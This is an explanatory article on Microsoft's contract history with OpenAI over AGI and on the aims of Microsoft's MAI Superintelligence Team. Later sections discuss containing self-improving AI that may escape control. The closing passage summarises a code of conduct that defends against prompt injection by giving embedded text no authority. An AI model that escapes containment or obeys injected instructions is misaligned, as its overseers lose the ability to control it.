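# Microsoft's MAI Superintelligence Team and the OpenAI agreement that made it possible

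## What kept Microsoft from building its own AGI before October 2025?

The MAI Superintelligence Team is a research group inside Microsoft AI, a division Microsoft created in March 2024. Microsoft announced the team on 6 November 2025, with Mustafa Suleyman, the division's chief executive, as its leader and Karén Simonyan as chief scientist. The team's job is to build Microsoft's own frontier models, which are models at or near the highest general capability available at the time. Its goal is what Suleyman calls "humanist superintelligence", very capable AI that serves people and stays under their control.

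Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or outperforms people across most tasks. Suleyman uses "superintelligence" to mean AI that goes far beyond human performance. Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025), however, defined both terms as systems that equal or surpass human intelligence across a broad set of disciplines. Bloomberg's *Microsoft to Pursue Superintelligence After OpenAI Deal* (2025) described the team's targets as more ambitious than AGI, and called AGI an "often ambiguous" term. The ambiguity mattered to Microsoft because its rights under its most important AI contract had depended on the term AGI since 2019.

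### The 2019 bargain

OpenAI started in December 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory and was at first a Microsoft cloud customer. The fullest account of how it became a partner comes from GeekWire, which reviewed more than 200 documents from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Musk's side chose the most recent batch of exhibits to support his case, so the record is partial. In 2016 OpenAI agreed to replace Amazon's cloud with Microsoft's Azure as its main platform. By early 2018 the relationship had soured, and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wrote that OpenAI was treating Microsoft "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs", the chips used to train AI.

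A year later Scott was arguing for a large investment. In June 2019 he told Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, and Bill Gates that he had become "very, very worried" about how far Microsoft trailed Google in training models. But Nadella later testified that Gates was clear in "wanting us to just do our own". Nadella and Scott chose OpenAI instead because they thought its work on large language models was more promising than the alternatives.

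Under the July 2019 deal, Microsoft invested $1 billion, with an option on a second billion, and received exclusive cloud computing rights and a commercial licence to OpenAI's technology. OpenAI had just set up a "capped-profit" company beneath its nonprofit, which could take investors' money but limited what each could earn. Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, doubted that returns would reach the cap and expected most of the money to come from Azure revenue. Fortune (2019) also noted that some of the cash might return to Microsoft as cloud purchases. Microsoft gained approval rights over "Major Decisions" such as a merger or a change of structure. These decisions required approval from limited partners who had contributed a majority of the partners' money, and Microsoft had contributed 85%, so it effectively had a veto. Further rounds followed, of up to $2 billion in March 2021 and $10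 billion in January 2023.

The licence Microsoft paid for covered only pre-AGI technology, and OpenAI kept AGI itself. In its July 2019 announcement, OpenAI said that it needed a great deal of capital for computing and that building a product would mean changing its focus. It would instead license "some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for commercialising them. Greg Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder, told Fortune that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation to license any given technology".

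### The AGI clause

The AGI clause made that boundary legally binding. Under it, Microsoft would lose rights once OpenAI reached AGI. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030*, the clause was meant to keep a potentially world-changing technology out of the hands of a single profit-driven company. The article, which draws on reporting by The Information, adds that "everyone laughed at" the clause when the companies agreed to it.

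The 36-page contract of 2019 became public only in 2026, as an exhibit in the Musk v. Altman trial. The Verge's *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) quotes its definition of AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". This wording is nearly identical to that in the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles from April 2018. Willison (2026) points out in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that an agreement that depends on knowing when AGI has arrived needs something more concrete. The definition does not specify how autonomous the system must be, or whether "most" work means most occupations, most hours or most wages, so two honest people could disagree about whether the same system qualifies.

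OpenAI's board had the power to decide whether OpenAI had achieved AGI, and Microsoft had no seat on it. If the board decided that it had, OpenAI could cut off Microsoft's access to its technology, which Willison says would make Microsoft's commercial rights to that technology null and void. Microsoft could expect little warning of the board's decisions. In November 2023, the directors dismissed Altman without consulting Microsoft, and Nadella heard 10 to 15 minutes before Altman did, GeekWire found. Microsoft's veto over "Major Decisions" gave it no say in the dismissal. Microsoft responded by preparing a new subsidiary for Altman and his colleagues, at an estimated cost of $25 billion, and dropped the plan when Altman returned to OpenAI.

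By then the companies had already added a second test. As part of the $10 billion investment in 2023 they expanded the clause to cover "Sufficient AGI". The Decoder describes the mechanism, again from The Information:

- OpenAI's board would determine whether its AI was capable of generating the maximum profits to which its investors were entitled.
- The AI did not have to have earned those profits. The capacity to earn them was enough.
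- Microsoft had to approve the method by which the board reached its finding.
- If the board made the finding, Microsoft's exclusive rights would end.

Accounts of this test cite two sums, $92 billion and about $100 billion. The first was the maximum return Microsoft could receive in 2023 as an investor in a capped-profit company, and that cap had risen by 2025. The Next Web's *Nadella feared Microsoft would become 'the next IBM.'*, reporting Nadella's testimony at the 2026 trial, links the $92 billion to the return Microsoft projected on $13 billion of investment, or about seven times its money. The second sum was the total profit due to all the earliest investors, including Microsoft, according to documents OpenAI gave investors, which Willison quotes via The Information. Microsoft's share thus made up most of the total, and the total is the better guide to how much profit the test required.

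Early coverage made the test sound harder to meet than it was. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, from December 2024, described systems that "need to generate" about $100 billion, and noted that OpenAI was losing money and expected no annual profit before 2029. On that reading, AGI was many years away by definition. If the test required only the capacity to generate the money, OpenAI's board could in principle have found it met based on a forecast, long before the money arrived. Microsoft's protection was its right to approve the method, which no account of the original 2019 test mentions.

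In 2025 the clause became the main obstacle in negotiations over OpenAI's plan to restructure as a more conventional company. Altman suggested that AGI was close. Nadella dismissed this as "AGI hype" and proposed his own test, which was whether the world economy grew 10% a year. Microsoft wanted to remove the clause, and OpenAI at first refused. The companies changed it in October 2025 and, on Willison's reading, ended it in April 2026.

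### The bar on Microsoft's own AGI

Besides the AGI clause, which governed what Microsoft could take from OpenAI, a separate restriction limited what Microsoft could build itself. The evidence for that restriction's terms is weaker because it comes from press reports, not a published contract.

The Wall Street Journal reported during the 2025 negotiations that Microsoft could not develop its own AGI until 2030. The Decoder, which relayed the report, attributed it to people familiar with the matter. The date resurfaced in November 2025 in coverage of Suleyman's interview with Business Insider. TelecomLive's *Microsoft AI CEO Mustafa Suleyman* credits Suleyman with disclosing the limit, but Windows Central's *OpenAI may have just handed Microsoft the keys to the AI kingdom*, which drew on the same interview, credits an unnamed person with knowledge of the agreement. Windows Central's account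 is more careful, so the date rests on unnamed sources in both the Journal's report and the November coverage. It is still plausible, since the contract itself was due to expire in 2030.

There is much better evidence that some restriction existed. Bloomberg stated without attribution that Microsoft "had agreed not to pursue AGI", and Bloomberg (2025) wrote in a December interview with Suleyman that the OpenAI deal had until recently limited his ability to break new ground. The joint announcement that OpenAI (2025) published with Microsoft on 28 October also suggests a restriction, because it gave Microsoft permission to pursue AGI alone or with other companies. Microsoft would hardly have needed that permission if it had already been free to do so.

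The scope of the bar is less certain. Ticong (2025), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*, describes it as a bar on using OpenAI's research to develop AGI independently, which would have left Microsoft free to pursue AGI with its own methods. Most other accounts don't limit the bar to OpenAI's research, and this broader version fits better with the second half of the restriction, a cap on the size of the models Microsoft could train.

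Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for 'superintelligence'*, wrote in Fortune that the agreement stopped Microsoft from building systems beyond a certain computing threshold, but they did not give the number. The claim comes from this report alone. Suleyman told them that "for a company of our scale, that's a big limitation", which confirms that he felt constrained but not the details of the cap.

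It is also unclear when either restriction began. Goldman and Kahn describe both as in force when Suleyman joined Microsoft in March 2024, the earliest date the reporting supports. The Verge's short item on the 2019 contract concerns the AGI definition and does not mention a bar. The restrictions could therefore date from the original deal, or the companies could have added them in the investment rounds of 2021 or 2023.

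### How a limit on training works

Goldman and Kahn explain that the cap was "measured in FLOPS", the number of calculations per second, and then call this a rough approximation of the cumulative computing power used in training. The two are different quantities. FLOPS, with a capital S, is a rate and describes how fast a computer works. The amount of work that goes into a model is its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations in the training run, which specialists count in FLOP (floating-point operations). The rate and the total are related by time:

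training compute = operations per second × seconds of training

A cluster of chips that sustains 10^18 operations per second performs 8.64 × 10^24 operations in 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. A cluster one-tenth as fast reaches the same total in 1,000 days and could produce the same model. A cap on the rate would therefore only slow down a developer willing to wait, while a cap on the total limits how much training any one model can receive. For this reason, a contract about training would normally count total operations. The cap on Microsoft very probably did too, and the "S" was a mistake in terminology.

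Such a cap also limits model size only indirectly. Microsoft could have made a model larger within a fixed compute budget, but only by training it on less text. A common rule of thumb estimates the number of operations in training as six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) times the number of tokens (roughly, word fragments) in the training text. By that rule, 8.64 × 10^24 operations would train a model of 100 billion parameters on 14.4 trillion tokens, or one of 200 billion parameters on 7.2 trillion.

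A compute threshold is easier to apply than a ban on "AGI", because engineers can estimate the number of operations in a training run beforehand and check it afterwards. Whether a system counts as AGI is a matter of judgement, as the history of the clause shows.

### Microsoft AI under the restriction

Microsoft hired Suleyman while these terms were in force. He had co-founded DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google bought in 2014, and then the startup Inflection. *Mustafa Suleyman, DeepMind and Inflection Co-founder, joins Microsoft to lead Copilot*, Nadella's memo of March 2024, announced his arrival. Nadella created a new organisation, Microsoft AI, with Suleyman as chief executive, to advance Copilot, the company's AI assistant, and its "other consumer AI products and research". Simonyan, a co-founder of Inflection and its chief scientist, became chief scientist of Microsoft AI, and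 several Inflection colleagues came too. The teams behind Copilot, the Bing search engine and the Edge browser moved under Suleyman, as did a group working on generative AI.

Scott kept responsibility for AI strategy across the company. Nadella also told employees that Microsoft would keep building infrastructure "in support of OpenAI's foundation model roadmap" and would build products on OpenAI's models. Under this division of labour, OpenAI made the large general-purpose models and Microsoft AI made consumer products.

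The restriction still allowed Microsoft to build some models. Windows Report's *Mustafa Suleyman Says Microsoft Now Free to Chase AGI* lists two kinds of permitted work, smaller models and post-training. Post-training means training a finished model further to improve its behaviour or suit it to a task, and it usually takes far less computing than the original training. According to TelecomLive, Microsoft post-trained OpenAI's models for specific applications. Microsoft also had its own small models, including the Phi family, which The Decoder describes as a cheaper alternative that Microsoft developed after the failure of OpenAI's "Arrakis", a model meant to cut running costs. Microsoft AI also trained its own general language model, MAI-1-preview, and released it in August 2025, two months before the restriction ended.

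In early 2025 Suleyman presented this position as a choice. Microsoft would build "off-frontier" models, three to six months behind OpenAI's, and "play a very tight second", according to Windows Central. That could make commercial sense, since a follower can avoid some of the leader's expensive mistakes. But the contract required something close to this strategy, and by November Suleyman was calling the contract a big limitation. It is hard to tell from outside how much of the earlier plan was preference.

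Microsoft also found it difficult to follow OpenAI closely, because it had a licence to the technology but not always the knowledge to reproduce it. The Decoder, summarising The Information, says that Suleyman struggled to replicate OpenAI's models and complained for weeks that OpenAI was not meeting its contractual obligations, at one point to Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer. OpenAI shared information selectively, and Microsoft's teams found it hard to understand techniques such as "chain of thought", in which a model works through intermediate steps before it answers.

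Suleyman told Goldman and Kahn that by November 2025 Microsoft AI had spent about a year on a "self-sufficiency effort", buying chips and recruiting researchers so it could train frontier models itself. During that year, Microsoft was also trying to extend its access to OpenAI's best models.

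## What did the October 2025 agreement allow, and how much of it still stands?

The talks ended on 28 October 2025, when Microsoft and OpenAI announced a new agreement. Microsoft filed the joint announcement with the US securities regulator the next day, but the filing did not include the contract. The public therefore has only the two companies' joint summary of the terms, which leaves out some important details.

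### Microsoft's freedom to build AGI

The announcement contains two separate provisions on Microsoft's own AGI work. The first lets Microsoft pursue AGI alone or with other companies, without conditions. It ended the earlier bar on doing so, and Microsoft announced its superintelligence team nine days later. The second provision says that if Microsoft uses OpenAI's intellectual property (IP) to develop AGI, the resulting models must stay within "compute thresholds" until OpenAI declares AGI.

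Microsoft can therefore train a model of any size with its own methods, code and data. The limit applies only if it uses OpenAI's IP, and it is unclear how much use would count. Copying OpenAI's training code presumably would, but Microsoft's engineers have worked with OpenAI's technology for years, and the announcement does not specify whether applying what they learned from it would also count. This uncertainty gives Microsoft a practical reason to develop its largest models separately from OpenAI's.

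OpenAI and Microsoft did not disclose the thresholds, describing them only as "significantly larger than the size of systems used to train leading models today". Taken literally, "systems used to train" means computers, so the thresholds would limit the size of a cluster. A limit on training compute would make more sense, for the same reason as with the earlier cap, but the wording is ambiguous.

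"Today" also meant October 2025, so the threshold becomes more restrictive as leading models grow. To use invented figures, if the threshold was ten times the training compute of the largest model that month, and the compute used for the largest models then quadrupled each year, leading models would reach the threshold in about 20 months (4^1.66 is about 10), around the middle of 2027. The limit could therefore start to matter within a few years of signing, though only for models built with OpenAI's IP.

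### What each side gained

OpenAI's main gain was its restructuring. It turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that pursues a stated public purpose as well as profit, and the OpenAI nonprofit kept control. Fortune reported that the deal lifted a restriction on raising capital that dated from 2019. Microsoft had an effective veto over the restructuring, and OpenAI also needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California not to object. Delaware's issued a "statement of no objection". California's secured concessions on charitable assets and safety, then said he would not oppose the plan in court.

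Microsoft received roughly 27% of the new company, a stake the announcement valued at about $135 billion. Those figures imply that OpenAI as a whole was worth about $500 billion ($135 billion ÷ 0.27). Microsoft's share would have been 32.5% if OpenAI's recent funding rounds had not diluted it.

In January 2025, Microsoft had described a contract that ran through 2030 and gave it rights to use OpenAI's IP in products such as Copilot. The October agreement also extended its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032. These rights now covered models that OpenAI developed after reaching AGI, subject to "appropriate safety guardrails", which the companies did not define. Microsoft would keep its access after AGI, but its licence would no longer be exclusive.

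Microsoft's rights to research IP would end sooner, at the end of 2030 or when AGI was verified, whichever came first. The companies defined research IP as the confidential methods used to develop models and systems. The category includes models that OpenAI intends only for research or internal use. It excludes model architectures, model weights (the numbers a model learns in training), the code for running and fine-tuning models, and data-centre technology, all of which Microsoft could keep using. But if OpenAI kept its strongest model only for internal use, that model would count as research IP, and Microsoft's rights to it could lapse years before 2032.

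An independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI, so the board could no longer decide alone. The announcement does not specify who appoints the panel, how many experts sit on it, what evidence they need or what definition of AGI they would apply.

Under the computing terms, OpenAI committed to buy a further $250 billion of Azure services, and Microsoft in turn gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's new computing capacity. Microsoft had already given up much of its cloud exclusivity in January 2025, when it accepted that right of first refusal instead and allowed OpenAI to build extra capacity of its own, mainly for research and training. Fortune nonetheless described the October change as Microsoft relinquishing cloud exclusivity.

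The agreement also let OpenAI develop products with other companies, release some open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download) and serve US national security customers on any cloud. Microsoft's IP rights no longer extended to OpenAI's consumer hardware. But until AGI, Azure would remain the only cloud for OpenAI's application programming interface (API), through which other companies' software uses its models.

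### The dispute over Amazon

The Azure provision came under strain within four months. On 27 February 2026, OpenAI announced new funding and partners, including Amazon. *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (Foley, 2026) reports that Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, OpenAI would buy a large quantity of Amazon's AI chips, and Amazon's cloud division, AWS, would be the exclusive outside distributor of Frontier, OpenAI's platform for managing teams of AI agents.

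In a joint statement with OpenAI the same day, Microsoft said that nothing had changed: its licence was still exclusive, the revenue share continued, and the contract kept its definition of AGI and its process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it.

However, the statement described Azure's exclusivity as covering "stateless" APIs, a word the October announcement didn't use. A stateless API handles each request separately and keeps no data from earlier ones. The qualifier seems to have allowed Amazon to offer services that do keep such data, but the statement required any stateless calls arising from the Amazon partnership to run on Azure.

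The compromise lasted two months. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, citing The Information, reports that Microsoft feared OpenAI's plans to sell through AWS might breach the Azure contract, and that Altman and Nadella negotiated a settlement themselves.

### The April 2026 amendment

OpenAI and Microsoft announced the amended agreement on 27 April 2026 (OpenAI, 2026). Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. OpenAI can sell all its products through any cloud, although they will launch first on Azure unless Microsoft cannot support them and chooses not to.

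The revenue-sharing terms also changed. Microsoft used to pay OpenAI 20% of its revenue from selling OpenAI's models through Azure, but has stopped, The Decoder reports. OpenAI continues to pay Microsoft through 2030, but the total is now capped. Axios' *OpenAI loosens Microsoft ties as Musk trial begins* gives the rate as 20% of revenue. The payments are also "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", so reaching AGI would no longer end them.

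Both sides gave something up. The October terms set no final date for the revenue share, so payments could have continued until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft exchanged that open-ended but uncertain income for payments with a fixed end date and a cap. OpenAI gained access to more customers and a cap on what it owes, which Axios considered helpful for a stock-market listing.

| Term | Before October 2025 | From 28 October 2025 | From 27 April 2026 |
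|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's own AGI work | Not allowed, reportedly until 2030 | Allowed, alone or with others | Not mentioned |
| Compute limit on Microsoft's models | A general cap, according to one press report | Only for AGI work that uses OpenAI's IP, until AGI | Not mentioned |
| Decision that AGI exists | OpenAI's board | OpenAI declares, an expert panel verifies | Not mentioned |
| Licence to models and products | Through 2030, at risk on AGI | Through 2032, exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, non-exclusive |
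| Research IP | No separate public term | Through 2030 or verified AGI, if sooner | Not mentioned |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | Revenue share through 2030 | Revenue share until verified AGI | Revenue share through 2030, with a cap |
| OpenAI's API | Only on Azure | Only on Azure until AGI | Any cloud |
| OpenAI's computing | Microsoft has right of first refusal | No such right; $250 billion Azure commitment | Azure is primary cloud; commitment not mentioned |

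### If a panel had verified AGI in 2028

An example makes the difference easier to see. Suppose that OpenAI declared AGI and the panel verified it on 1 July 2028. Under the October terms, Microsoft would have lost:

- the exclusivity of its licence to OpenAI's IP
- Azure's exclusivity for OpenAI's API
- its rights to research IP, two and a half years early
- its share of OpenAI's later revenue, though probably not payments already owed, since the October agreement had spread these over a longer period.

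Microsoft would have kept its shares and its non-exclusive access to models and products through 2032. The compute thresholds applied only before AGI, so from July 2028 Microsoft could also have built AGI models of any size with the OpenAI technology it still had rights to.

Under the April terms, the panel's decision would not end any of the rights in the announcement, with the possible exception of research IP. Microsoft already lost its exclusivity in April 2026, and the revenue share continues through 2030 unless it reaches the cap first. Microsoft would still lose its rights to research IP in 2028 if that part of the October agreement remains in force.

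The cap may make the protected revenue share worth less than it appears. The companies have not disclosed the cap, but PitchBook's *An Eye on OpenAI* (2026) put it at $38 billion and expected OpenAI to reach it around 2028. At a rate of 20%, OpenAI would reach that amount after $190 billion of revenue. If PitchBook is right, payments to Microsoft would stop at about the same time as in the October version of the example, but the cap would end them rather than a panel's finding of AGI.

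### What the April announcement leaves open

The evidence supports Foley's and The Decoder's conclusion that the AGI clause was gone, but only for the licence and the revenue share. Foley based that conclusion on the phrase about technology progress, which concerns only OpenAI's payments. Two other October terms, the research rights and the compute thresholds, also depended on AGI, and the April announcement mentions neither.

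The October terms on research IP probably still apply. The companies called the April deal an "amended agreement", and an amendment normally leaves a contract's other terms as they were. The 2032 date covers "models and products", the words the October announcement used for rights separate from research IP, so it gives no reason to think that Microsoft's research rights last beyond 2030. If those rights still depend on verified AGI, the companies also still need the panel or a replacement.

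This is an inference from a short public summary, which could have omitted changes to either term. Microsoft's permission to pursue AGI on its own is more likely to remain in force, since Microsoft had little reason to give it up in a deal that loosened ties on both sides.

Microsoft's later filings do not resolve the question. The passage on the partnership in Microsoft's *Form 10-K* (2026), its annual report for the year to June 2026, refers to the October 2025 agreement and gives figures for investment and revenue, but does not cover the thresholds or research IP. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock-market listing in June 2026. A public prospectus could eventually disclose more, since companies going public in the United States generally have to file their material contracts.

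The evidence about the $250 billion Azure commitment is better. Foley notes that Microsoft's backlog of cloud orders had reached $625 billion in the last quarter of 2025 and that OpenAI accounted for 45% of it, or about $281 billion. Microsoft had therefore booked OpenAI's purchases as contracted business before the April amendment. *OpenAI rapporte 10 milliards de dollars à Microsoft en seulement trois mois* (24matins, October 2026) still listed the $250 billion among OpenAI's planned purchases, though the French news site may have just repeated the original announcement.

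### How far the companies still depend on each other

The looser terms have not reduced the money passing between the companies. In the year to June 2026, Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI, including revenue-share payments, which was about 7% of its $331.8 billion total. At the end of the year, OpenAI had not yet paid $6.0 billion of the revenue Microsoft had booked.

OpenAI's share of Microsoft's revenue then rose quickly. Bishop (2026) reported in GeekWire's *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in the quarter to September 2026, about 11% of its revenue. By his account, that was more than Microsoft made from Xbox, from search and advertising, or from Windows PC licensing and Surface devices. At that pace, OpenAI would bring Microsoft $40 billion a year. Microsoft's annual report had stated that no single customer accounted for more than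 10% of its sales, but that would change if OpenAI's share stayed at that quarter's level for a full year.

These figures combine Azure purchases with the revenue share, and they measure sales, not profit. *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B, beating expectations* (Bishop, 2026) gives Azure's revenue for the same quarter. OpenAI supplied at most about 30% of that revenue, which would be its share if Microsoft had counted all $10 billion as Azure revenue.

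Microsoft also remains a large shareholder in OpenAI, although new funding and the restructuring had reduced its stake to about 25% by June 2026. By then it had paid $11.9 billion of the $13.0 billion it had promised. Its OpenAI investments added $6.5 billion to its income that year, mostly through an accounting gain from the restructuring, after a loss of $4.8 billion the year before.

Microsoft's products still use OpenAI's technology. On its earnings call for the March 2026 quarter, Microsoft told investors that it was "innovating on OpenAI IP" to improve features in Copilot and lower its costs. In March 2026, OpenAI warned prospective investors that Microsoft supplied "a substantial portion of our financing and compute" and listed the relationship among the risks to its business, according to The Standard's *OpenAI warns Microsoft ties pose risk ahead of potential IPO CNBC reports*.

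## Who runs the MAI Superintelligence Team, and what does it say it is for?

Suleyman (2025) introduced the team in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, an essay about what AI is for. He wrote that he wanted the team to be the best place in the world to research and build AI, "bar none".

Simonyan, the team's chief scientist, had worked on several of the advances that led to current models. At Oxford in 2014, he and Andrew Zisserman showed that image-recognition networks became more accurate with many more layers, up to 19, and their network, VGG, became a standard tool. At DeepMind he helped develop WaveNet, which generated realistic speech, and AlphaZero, which learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. He also co-wrote the 2022 Chinchilla paper, which showed that laboratories had been making language models too large and training them on too little text. Its 70-billion-parameter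 model, trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, beat one four times larger that had used about the same training compute.

The team also recruited from rival laboratories. Its launch page, *MAI's Superintelligence Team is built to pursue a bold new vision* (Suleyman, 2025), called the team "small but exceptional" and invited applications in pre-training (the main, most expensive stage of training), post-training, multimodal work, infrastructure and products. A laboratory needs these skills to build general-purpose models from scratch.

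### The changes of 2026

In March 2026 Microsoft reorganised Copilot, promoted a former Snap executive, and moved Suleyman from running the assistant to building models, though he kept his title. In September, *Microsoft AI chief* (Herrera, 2026) still called him chief executive of Microsoft AI and said he led the company's model development.

Ali Farhadi arrived at about the time of the reorganisation, along with colleagues from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a Seattle research institute that Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen set up in 2014. In August 2026 GeekWire described Farhadi as head of the Superintelligence team and corporate vice president of AI. He has been a professor at the University of Washington for nearly 15 years. After Apple bought his startup, Xnor.ai, he led machine-learning work at Apple for more than three years, then became Ai2's chief executive.

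Farhadi had expanded open-source AI development at Ai2. He told GeekWire that he was still "a big advocate of open source", but Microsoft has not released its frontier models as open source and seems to have no plans to do so soon. Open release would fit poorly with Suleyman's emphasis on control, because a developer cannot shut down copies of a model that other people have downloaded.

Farhadi very probably reports to Suleyman, directly or through someone else. The team is part of Microsoft AI, which Suleyman runs, and building models became Suleyman's main job in March. This is an inference from the organizational structure, since GeekWire's profile does not name Farhadi's manager. By the same inference, Suleyman still sets the team's direction but has handed over its daily running, though he said in November 2025 that he would lead it.

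Simonyan's current position is less certain. The firm evidence that he was chief scientist dates from November 2025, before Farhadi arrived. The GeekWire profile does not mention him, but this is only weak evidence of a change, since a short article about one manager could easily leave out a colleague.

### The argument for humanist superintelligence

Suleyman expects a superintelligence to have an open-ended "learning to learn" ability, which would probably let it keep improving itself until it far exceeded people at every activity. Its developers would have to contain it, meaning secure and control it, and align it, which he explains as making it "care" enough about humans not to harm them.

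Suleyman thinks this work would have to continue "in perpetuity", because a system that keeps changing may later behave differently from how it did in a safety test. Every company, startup and government would also have to take part, and malicious users and hobbyists would still need to be dealt with.

He then concedes that nobody knows how to guarantee safety. No developer, safety researcher or policy expert he has met has "a reassuring answer", and he invites readers to prove him wrong. He thinks developers should consider every route, including those that lead away from superintelligence or to an alternative form of it, but he does not conclude that research should stop.

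Suleyman's alternative is humanist superintelligence. Microsoft would start from particular problems, such as medical diagnosis, and build systems that tend to be specific to one domain and have real limits on their autonomy. He expects these to pose "less severe alignment or containment challenges" than a single system designed to outperform everyone at everything. He also puts avoiding harm ahead of accelerating.

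Suleyman's argument depends on the claim that narrower systems are safer. He gives little support for it, but there is a reasonable case. Developers can test a diagnostic system on the kinds of patients it will diagnose. The system doesn't need access to bank accounts or its own training code, and a doctor can review its advice before anyone acts on it. Most importantly, a system that can't improve itself avoids the problem he started with, which is that developers would have to align a self-improving system again after every change it made to itself.

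This case has two weaknesses. First, a narrow product can depend on a general model. The medical system Suleyman cites as his example is an "orchestrator" that coordinates general-purpose language models, so someone still has to make those models safe. Second, a narrow system can be dangerous in its own domain. With a cybersecurity model, for example, much of what helps a defender find a flaw would also help an attacker. Restricting a system to one domain may therefore do more to prevent loss of control than to prevent misuse.

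In one passage, Suleyman claims more than his argument supports. He writes that humanist superintelligence would always serve human interests "regardless of the status of frontier safety and alignment research". That could be true only if limits on domain and autonomy were enough by themselves, but he had just argued that they make the problems "less severe".

### Objections to the essay

The first application Suleyman describes is an AI companion that would help everyone learn, work, organise their lives and feel supported, which is hardly domain-specific. He could reply that he wrote only that humanist systems "tend towards" specific domains, and that a general assistant can still be safe if it has little autonomy. But he also wants the companion to "get things done", and it will need more autonomy as it does more for its user without asking. The other two applications he lists, medicine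 and clean energy, fit his definition better. Suleyman has not run Copilot, the obvious Microsoft product to become such a companion, since March 2026.

His position on competition is also awkward. Suleyman rejects "narratives about a race to AGI", yet he wants the world's best AI laboratory and advertises it to recruits as "lean" and "fast-moving". These aims are compatible if "best" refers to quality and safety, and he writes that Microsoft will not build superintelligence "at any cost". But the essay gives no rule for when to slow down, such as a capability or failed test that would make the team delay a model, so outsiders cannot check whether avoiding harm really comes first.

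Suleyman raises a third difficulty, which he calls a collective action problem. Less safe forms of superintelligence may develop faster and operate more freely, so a careful company could fall behind without reducing the danger to everyone else. This is probably the most serious objection, because it follows from his own claim that containment requires everyone to take part, and limits on Microsoft's systems do nothing to contain an unlimited one built elsewhere.

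His answer is coordination between companies and governments. The essay does not go into how this would work, but he was more specific by September 2026, when he told Herrera that coordination meant disclosing "how capable your models are to responsible third parties". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had just promised outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access to his company. Suleyman said that laboratories had discussed such evaluators for years and listed what still stood in the way:

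- finding a neutral third party
- defining what an evaluator inside a company would do
- setting a start date
- settling the details with regulators.

He declined to say whether Microsoft would join a safety pact that Altman had hinted at. Nadella welcomed "deliberate pacing" at about the same time (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*). Neither statement committed Microsoft to delaying a model, but both suggest that the company isn't only trying to win a race.

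Fortune criticized the superintelligence label as better marketing than science. A system that only diagnoses disease would not meet Suleyman's definition of superintelligence, which covers all conceivable activities. Chess programs have beaten the best human players for decades, but few people call them superintelligent. Suleyman's phrase "medical superintelligence" makes a much smaller claim than "superintelligence" alone, and it is more defensible because researchers can test whether a system outperforms doctors at a defined task.

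### From containment to cost

Farhadi describes the team's work in quite a different tone. He told GeekWire that the priority was to build high-quality models, which the article summarised as "both generalist and domain-specific". He expects companies to compete more on cost, reliability, specialisation and large-scale deployment than on building larger models that win benchmarks. Asked about AGI, he replied, "I don't understand what that means."

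Suleyman had already rejected a race towards AGI, so the remark about it is less of a break than it sounds. The reason for specialising has changed more. Suleyman favoured domain-specific systems because he thought they would be easier to control, whereas Farhadi favours them because a narrower model can match or beat a bigger one "at a fraction of a cost". Microsoft's executives call their approach a "hill-climbing machine", meaning that a model keeps improving within a domain. They combine it with "frontier tuning", which adapts a frontier model to a customer's work while keeping the customer's data and methods out of shared models.

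For now, both reasons lead to similar products. They would conflict if general models became cheap enough to replace specialised ones, or if customers wanted agents that worked longer without supervision. Cost would then be a reason to build the general or more autonomous system, despite Suleyman's argument for a limited one. Farhadi did stress trust in the interview, but mostly as a reason for businesses to choose Microsoft.

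Microsoft AI's description of its aim has also become broader. By July 2026, its *Discover and build with the latest MAI models* defined the vision as "world-class models that are as safe as they are capable", meant to amplify human potential. Unlike the essay's definition, this one does not include limited autonomy or specific domains. The change is partly one of emphasis, though, because Suleyman's short launch page in November 2025 had left them out too, promising "the safest, most capable systems that keep humans in control".

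Suleyman still voiced the original concern in September 2026, when he told Herrera that "we don't want to create something that we can't control".

### The Humanist AI Code of Conduct

Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, published as a draft on 14 September 2026, is the fullest attempt to turn the essay into rules. Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI in practice* (2026) opened a public consultation on it the same day. The draft is 37 pages long (Revell, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, 2026). Suleyman described it to Reuters as a constitution of sorts for future models. The Reuters report, carried by Deccan Chronicle as *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026), adds that the document had been in development for five to six months, so work began around the time of the March reorganisation.

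The code ranks the instructions a model may receive, with the code itself first, the operator's policies second and the user's preferences third (Hennis, 2026, *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second*). An operator is a person or organisation that builds products on MAI models through Microsoft's API. Text that a model meets while working, such as a web page, a file or a message from another AI system, has no authority by default. This is a defence against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model will read.

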